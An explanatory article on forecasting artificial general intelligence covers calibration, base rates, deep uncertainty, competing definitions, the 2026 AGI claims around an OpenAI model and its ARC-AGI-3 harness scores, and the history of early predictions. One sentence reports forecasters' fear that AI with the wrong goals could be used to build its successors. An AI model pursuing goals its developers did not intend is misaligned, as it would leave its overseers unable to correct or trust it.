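# Forecasting artificial general intelligence under deep uncertainty, and the case for caution

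## What is being forecast, and what deep uncertainty means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People have forecast its arrival since the 1950s. These forecasts are called timelines, and governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around them. Specialists still disagree about the date, what the term should cover, and whether a probability can express the uncertainty.

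The gap between forecasts was very wide in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds timeline models, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the human researchers at an AI company sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed a large panel in April and May, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert put AGI at 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on earlier and mostly short-range questions, put it at 2047.

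These forecasts concern different events, so both could come true. The AI Futures event requires AI to outdo people only at AI research, whereas the panel's AGI question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, caps the cost, and requires most panellists to agree that AGI has arrived. But the choice of event does not explain the whole gap. Lifland's group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while the panel's answers, as worked out below, imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of that difference may reflect the six months of news between the two forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the field in general in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. They argue that definitions explain some of the disagreement,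 but that a good deal remains when people share a definition and the same information.

The 2027 event had not happened early. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### The basic tools

A timeline is most useful as a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that the AGI event would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on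 the other. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, these estimates make AGI more likely than not from about 2057, some seven years after the headline year of 2050.

A median year is also easy to confuse with a most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, and 5% in each year from 2031 to 2039. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without the event. If it does, the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to total 100%, which moves the median to the end of 2031 even though the forecaster has changed no opinion about how the technology works. Confusion between the median and the mode arose over *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues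 (2025), whose title many could take for a prediction of the date. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events is well calibrated if about seven occur. But even someone whose 70% is exactly right will see five or fewer occur about one time in seven, so judging calibration requires a long list of settled questions. No such list exists for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues count among the chief weaknesses of the field.

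The Brier score puts a single number on accuracy. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | did not happen (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
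| 20% | did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A bolder forecaster who said 100%, 100% and 0% would have been right twice and still scored 0.33, because squaring penalizes a confident miss heavily. In a real case from August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred from METR's estimates that AI had reached that speedup. If they are right, that forecast has a squared gap of more than 0.92, out of a possible 1.

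Forecasters without a model often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the outcome occurred. The set of cases they count is called the reference class, and the choice of class strongly affects the estimate. For example, a forecaster might list forty ambitious research goals that scientists once thought within reach and find that ten succeeded within thirty years, a base rate of 25%. A colleague might object that AGI attracts far more money than most of those goals did, count only the eight best-funded ones, and find that four succeeded, a base rate of 50%. The second class resembles AGI more closely, but it is so small that one fewer success would have lowered the rate to 38%.

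The time horizon measures what an AI system can do now, and forecasters extend its trend into the future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a system is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR times professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve passes through 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long a system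 can work alone, since AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest update that by November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. But METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and the November update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. The tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down, so METR cautions that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Anyone who turns the trend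 into a date for AGI therefore has to add an assumption about which horizon would be enough.

### From risk to deep uncertainty

All these tools depend on there being a probability to estimate. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished cases where that assumption holds from cases where it doesn't. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many out of ten thousand will. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of AGI looks like a textbook case of uncertainty, and the dispute over reference classes is about whether it belongs to any group of instances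 at all.

Knight does not rule out assigning probabilities to unique events. Knight observed that people facing a single case still express their opinion as a probability, and feel towards it as they would towards any other. In Knight's view, if the case really stands alone, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Knight thought that few decisions stand alone, because similar ones recur over a lifetime, but made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Those who fear a catastrophe from AGI see it in much the same terms. Knight's work might be cited against AGI probabilities, but it also gives some support for using them.

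Knight also pointed out that even when events are too different to group, one can group a single person's judgments, and these show some regularity. Modern tests of forecasters use this idea by measuring each person's calibration across elections, prices and epidemics. The opinions of well-calibrated forecasters then get more weight on new questions. Knight expected this approach to work only "within narrow limits", and it is unclear whether skill at questions that settle within a year or two carries over to forecasting AGI.

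The idea of deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed it at RAND for policy with effects decades ahead, and tried it out on sustainable development. By their definition, a decision involves deep uncertainty when analysts do not know, or the parties to the decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

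1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces relate to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree on", there can be deep uncertainty even when each forecaster is confident. Lifland's group may feel fairly sure of its forecast, and a sceptic may feel equally sure of the opposite. The deep uncertainty then lies with the minister or company board that has to listen to both. Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel describe five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance.

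Every part of the definition applies to AGI. Forecasters disagree about models, for example. In February 2026, a METR researcher simplified the AI Futures model, using deliberately conservative assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. The AI Futures model relied on AI reaching full automation of coding and superhuman "research taste" (roughly, skill in choosing which experiments are worth running), but the simpler model does not. Lifland's group forecast 2027 nine months later, partly because of newer evidence, so the structure of the models does not explain the whole five-year difference.

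Even people who share a model disagree about probabilities. The AI Futures forecasters each put their own parameter settings into a common model, and they gave a range of 35–65% for white-collar automation before 2028, which runs from "probably not" to "probably". Sarma et al. note the same kind of disagreement within organisations, where people with similar training draw very different timelines from the same data.

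Disagreement about values is a different problem because it affects how people use the forecast but not the forecast date. In an example from the same RAND review, a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same probabilities and still weigh the security risks against the gains from innovation quite differently.

AGI forecasters also disagree about what they are forecasting, a kind of dispute that the 2003 definition of deep uncertainty does not include. Climate modellers who disagree about how far temperatures will rise still mean the same thing by temperature. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be correct, because the first is talking about what a system can do and the second about what it does to the economy. This dispute comes before the other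 three, which concern models, probabilities and values, and it is the easiest to reduce because forecasters can write down what would count as AGI. Doing so does not resolve the other three.

Sarma's team still see real predictive signal for AGI in the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the regular improvement in performance as computing power and data increase. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. This is an objection to basing a policy on a single forecast. Forecasts can still help identify the futures a policy should be able to withstand.

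### Caution in belief and caution in action

People who call for caution about AGI may mean caution in belief (holding less confidence in any predicted date for its arrival) or caution in action (guarding against bad outcomes). Caution in action could include drawing up contingency plans, testing systems more thoroughly or slowing their development.

Becoming less certain about when AGI will arrive can raise the probability a forecaster gives to early arrival. For example, a forecaster might be so sure of a date around 2050 that they give AGI before 2030 only a 1% chance. After reading about the poor record of such forecasts, they spread their probability over more years in both directions, and the chance they give to AGI before 2030 rises to, say, 10%. For a forecaster who began with 60% on 2027, the same humility would make early arrival seem less likely.

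Doubt about when AGI will arrive does not by itself settle whether to act. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of L units if AGI came before 2030. By simple expected value, the precaution is worth taking at a 1% probability only if L is more than 100, and at 10% only if L is more than 10. The higher probability reduces the loss needed to justify the precaution, but the size of that loss and the assumption that the precaution works still need separate support. Defence planners, whom Sarma and colleagues hold up as a model, can prepare for contingencies without agreeing on how likely they are because they have already judged the consequences grave enough and the plans worth having. Someone else with the same doubts about timelines could reasonably object to an expensive measure because the forecast behind it is so uncertain.

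Someone can also be bold about the date and cautious about what to do. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace AI researchers in 2027, so they call it urgent to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced systems. They fear that companies will use AI with the wrong goals to build its successors, and that China will steal the method for training it. Someone who mainly fears a rival getting ahead might accept their date but consider a pause reckless.

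## Defining the event to be forecast

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so AGI forecasters have to choose an observable proxy. Researchers have used performance at paid work, scores on a set of mental abilities, speed of learning, or the vote of a panel. A system could pass one of these tests decades before it passes another.

### Tests of work

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI once it works autonomously and does better than people at "most economically valuable work" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). The definition doesn't specify which humans, what the systems may cost or whether physical work counts. "Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose AI outperforms people in six of ten equally large occupations, and the workers in those six earn 40% of all wages. AI then leads in most of the economy by headcount but not by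 pay. Each job's share of economic value also changes over time. When AI makes translation cheap, customers spend less on it, so translation makes up a smaller share of the total. AI could therefore improve every year and still fall short of "most", unless the definition fixes the jobs and their value at some date.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the use of an economic test. She told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter's test ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. This is a fair objection to calling what the test measures "intelligence", but it matters less to a finance ministry, which wants to know about wages.

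In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues use a definition similar to the one in OpenAI's charter, but they put less weight on autonomy and require only that AI perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system that just matched people at this work would meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

The big surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding definition. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran with 2,778 researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour meant that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". *High-level machine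 intelligence and full automation of labor* reproduces this last instruction, but readers often miss it. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas under the survey's wording it would have arrived even if law or habit kept a person in every job.

The meaning of HLMI has also changed. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term in a survey a decade earlier. Their questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined it only as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Using the two surveys to show how opinion has changed therefore means comparing forecasts of different events.

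The Forecasting Research Institute puts its AGI question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists and technologists whom it surveys every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's definition of AGI is the most detailed of the economic ones. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so it could cost up to $1,000 to do work for which a lawyer charges $200.

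LEAP is more lenient about cost than the HLMI question, and it leaves out physical work. It is strict about breadth, because AI that falls short in even one occupation does not count as AGI. It also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard does not rise as professionals use AI to get better at their jobs.

Because the panel itself judges whether the event has happened, its median of 2050 is a date for majority agreement, which could come well after the first system that qualifies. In a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the test is instead whether AI on the market can beat the best that any human achieves, across the great majority of job tasks that need no physical labour. This version compares AI with the best people instead of the 90th percentile, but does not require success in every occupation, so a forecaster could reasonably give the two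 versions different dates.

### Tests of ability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define several levels of AGI rather than a single threshold, and rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level of AGI, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. On this scale, a forecast of "AGI" is incomplete without a level, since the lowest one had already been reached by 2023.

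*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities that psychologists measure in people: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10%, and AGI requires 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. A system with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would get 90%, but its inability to store memories would make it unsuitable for most jobs. This test is easier than LEAP's in one respect, because it compares AI with one educated adult, and no single adult performs at the 90th percentile in every profession.

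François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. A program can become excellent at chess by playing millions of games, but its skill at chess is little evidence of how it would cope with a new game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Building on this, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

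Metaculus, a forecasting website, took the most literal approach and listed particular feats. Its "weak" AGI question asks for one system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a test of whether judges can tell it from a person in conversation) of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns;
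- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" question requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, score at least 75% in every subject of a broad academic exam and 90% on average, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its exam answers.

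These conditions are easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they can become outdated. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, so whoever settles the weak question has to imagine what its judges would have decided. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for the Metaculus questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even with the robot requirement included.

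### Whether the term names one thing

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so "general intelligence" is a reasonable summary of a person's abilities. AI systems' abilities are less even. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If abilities develop this unevenly, they may arrive at different times, with no single moment when general intelligence arrives.

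Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, concludes that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Johnson goes further, arguing that a high benchmark score cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

The disagreement extends to the people who popularised the idea. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, thinks today's models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet before it could reason. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, finds that Astra does only what he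 could do alone, but faster. He also considers the human level arbitrary.

One reply is that forecasters need to agree on what would count as AGI, but not on what AGI fundamentally is. Economists date recessions by convention, and people forecast them even though nature contains no exact boundary between a recession and a bad year. As long as two forecasters accept the same written conditions for AGI, they can disagree about it, score their forecasts and find out who was right, even if both think the word itself is hopeless.

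This reply answers the claim that AGI is impossible to forecast, but it is less effective against Johnson's point that a system can satisfy the written conditions without having what made people care about them. A program that passed the four weak Metaculus tests might change very little outside the laboratory. The remedy is to write conditions closer to the consequence of interest, such as doing whole jobs instead of passing exams, though these are harder to check. The problem is also smaller for the most capable systems, because one that did every task better and more cheaply than people would meet nearly every definition above. The choice of definition therefore matters most to those who forecast an early date.

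### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

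Neither of them specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out on September 10. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with a threshold set before Astra existed. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of ten very different tasks, with success on at least eight to count as strong evidence of generality.

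Much of the argument turned on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "provider adapter" also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Astra's setting for how much to reason made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the adapter:

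| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the effect should not have surprised OpenAI, which in July had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the same two features in its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage on this point. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

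Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For a comparison with people, there is a good case for using the adapter score, because the human players remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next and did not have to reconstruct everything from written notes.

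With the adapter, Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. The action count also covers only experience inside the game, while Chollet's definition takes account of everything a system learned beforehand. Astra's training gave it far more to draw on than any of the people had, which is close to Bach's complaint.

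Astra's results look quite different depending on the definition:

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability in language (Agüera y Arcas) | Earlier language models already had it | Yes, years before Astra |
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023 | Yes, years before Astra |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Strong in mathematics, coding and computer use, but without a comparison with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks | Plausible but not shown |
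| Ten-part cognitive profile | The main launch benchmarks do not measure all ten abilities, long-term memory in particular | Not shown |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with fewer actions than people | Shown for these games only |
| Metaculus, weak | Far harder mathematics than the SAT, but the conversation and Atari conditions need their own trials | Not shown |
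| Metaculus, strong | No demonstration that it can direct a robot to assemble the model car | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench; neither samples the whole economy | Not shown |
| LEAP | No comparison with 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation | Not shown |
| HLMI | Covers every task, including physical ones | No |
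| Full automation of labour | Covers every occupation, including physical ones | No |

Huang's statement is therefore true under definitions that earlier models had already met, but it lacks support under the definitions that forecasters use. "Not shown" does not mean "no", and for several rows nobody has run the test.

That same month OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote about it. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Whether the two models' achievements can be counted together depends on whether a definition of AGI requires a single system or allows a company's systems to be combined.

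### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides the clearest measurement of how wording affects forecasts. It randomly assigned AI researchers to the question about HLMI or the one about full automation, and received 1,714 answers to the first and 774 to the second. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

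The order of the two forecasts is as odd as the 69-year gap between them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. If machines can do every task, they can then do every occupation, so HLMI should come at the same time as full automation or later. The researchers surveyed put it much earlier. The survey assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain this. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean a small, separate piece of work, and "occupation" to mean a whole job, including its most awkward parts. Before asking about full automation, the survey also asked about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have focused attention on the hardest cases.

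The gap is much smaller for early dates. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The choice between these two questions therefore matters less to someone preparing for early arrival than to someone quoting the median.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. The survey asked some people for the chance of the event within a given number of years, and others for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The two forms should describe the same curve, but people give later forecasts when they have to supply the probability. Grace reported that in the 2016 round, people who named the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely gave a median of 40 years away, while people who gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimated that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for the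 same definition. AI Impacts explains in its methods *FAQ* that it keeps all the framings in every round because it knows the answers are sensitive to them. An individual forecaster can do the same by answering in both forms and trying to explain any difference.

How the analyst combines the answers also affects the result. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treating the two questions as versions of a single one about automating all tasks or occupations. Analysed this way, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. So the same survey can support both "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048". The researchers also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving a chance of 1% or less by 2048.

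AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the verdict "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, forecasts had already moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Anyone quoting the 2047 and 2116 figures should therefore give their date, October 2023.

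The survey's 2047 for HLMI and the 2047 that LEAP's superforecasters gave for AGI match by coincidence. The survey covers physical work and LEAP does not, the forecasts were made two and a half years apart, and the LEAP figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

### What LEAP's progress question measured

A summary of the answers can mislead even when the question is carefully written. LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

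A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the blogger titotal published a full analysis of the error. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both can answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible.

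A scenario can also be the closest match without fully occurring. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but had cured no diseases, panellists might still choose "rapid" as the closest of the three scenarios. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

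The original summary would be approximately right if the evidence in 2030 were so clear that nearly all panellists chose the same scenario, because the expected share and the probability would then be almost equal. That assumption is doubtful after September 2026, when well-informed people looked at the same model and disagreed about whether it was AGI. LEAP's AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

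### A checklist for resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. For AGI, they should settle at least the following:

- Tasks: which tasks count, who chooses them, and what share of them the system must complete. The list should have a fixed date. It should also be clear whether one system has to do everything, and which tools and memory it may use, since the harness alone moved Astra's score by more than 35 points.
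- Comparison group: unskilled people, typical professionals, the 90th percentile or the best in the world. Details matter here too. ARC Prize's human baseline is the median among players who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.
- Cost: the limit, and what goes into it. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human player at about $12.78 per game in fees, or less than a tenth of a cent if one counts only the electricity that would power a brain.
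- Reliability: how often the system must succeed at the same task. An assistant that gets each task right 98% of the time will get through a day of 20 tasks without a mistake only about two days in three.
- Physical work: in or out, and if it is in, whether the system may use any robot that exists or must come with its own.
- Judge: a named person, panel or test, with a substitute in case the first choice no longer exists.
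- Deadline: the last day that counts, and whether the relevant date is that of the first demonstration, the public release or the judge's decision. Companies have more capable models than they release, so these dates can be far apart.

A question that follows the list might read: "Before January 1, 2036, will a single AI system on public sale complete at least 90% of 500 non-physical work tasks at least as well as the median professional did in 2025? The tasks will be drawn at random from 50 occupations on a list published in 2027. The system must succeed in 19 of 20 attempts at each task, without human help, for no more than the professional's fee. Three assessors who do not know which work came from the AI will decide by majority."

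If nobody paid for that test, the question would resolve "no" whether or not a capable system existed. The person who writes the question should therefore secure the money in advance or name a panel to judge from the available evidence. LEAP chose a panel, which is cheaper and guarantees an answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting what the panellists will think.

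## What the predictions made from 1950 to 2015 show

The first people to forecast AGI seldom wrote down resolution criteria, so it is often hard to say how wrong they were. The mathematician Alan Turing was more definite than most. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a person after five minutes of questions (Turing, 1950). Ordinary computers had that much storage by 2000, but programs did not reliably meet the conversational standard until the large language models of the 2020s, so his prediction was about 25 years too early. He presented it as a conjecture, and thought conjectures did no harm as long as nobody confused them with proved facts.

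### The optimists

Later pioneers made broader claims with closer deadlines. Muehlhauser read many of the original texts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found that people often exaggerate the claims in them (*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, 2016).

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years computers would become world chess champion and write music that critics would value. Simon delivered their speech to operations researchers that November, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote another ten-year prediction from it, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Simon and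 Newell gave no date more specific than "a visible future" for machines that could handle every problem the human mind has tackled.

Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. This only partly defends the prediction, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them. Simon still predicted that machines would be able to do everything, though not that they would do it all more cheaply than people, and in 1985 they could not do everything.

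The British mathematician I. J. Good attached uncertainty to most of his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, but his 1965 forecast was a much smaller error than Simon's. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is about 0.30, compared with 1 for a flat assertion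 that turns out false.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was more confident, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder prediction to Minsky, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe the denial. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey as fit to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher Darrach had spent time with said many of the quotations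 were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of a colleague, John McCarthy, that success could take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. The 1970 quotation should not count as a forecast, but the 1967 one is authentic and was also wrong.

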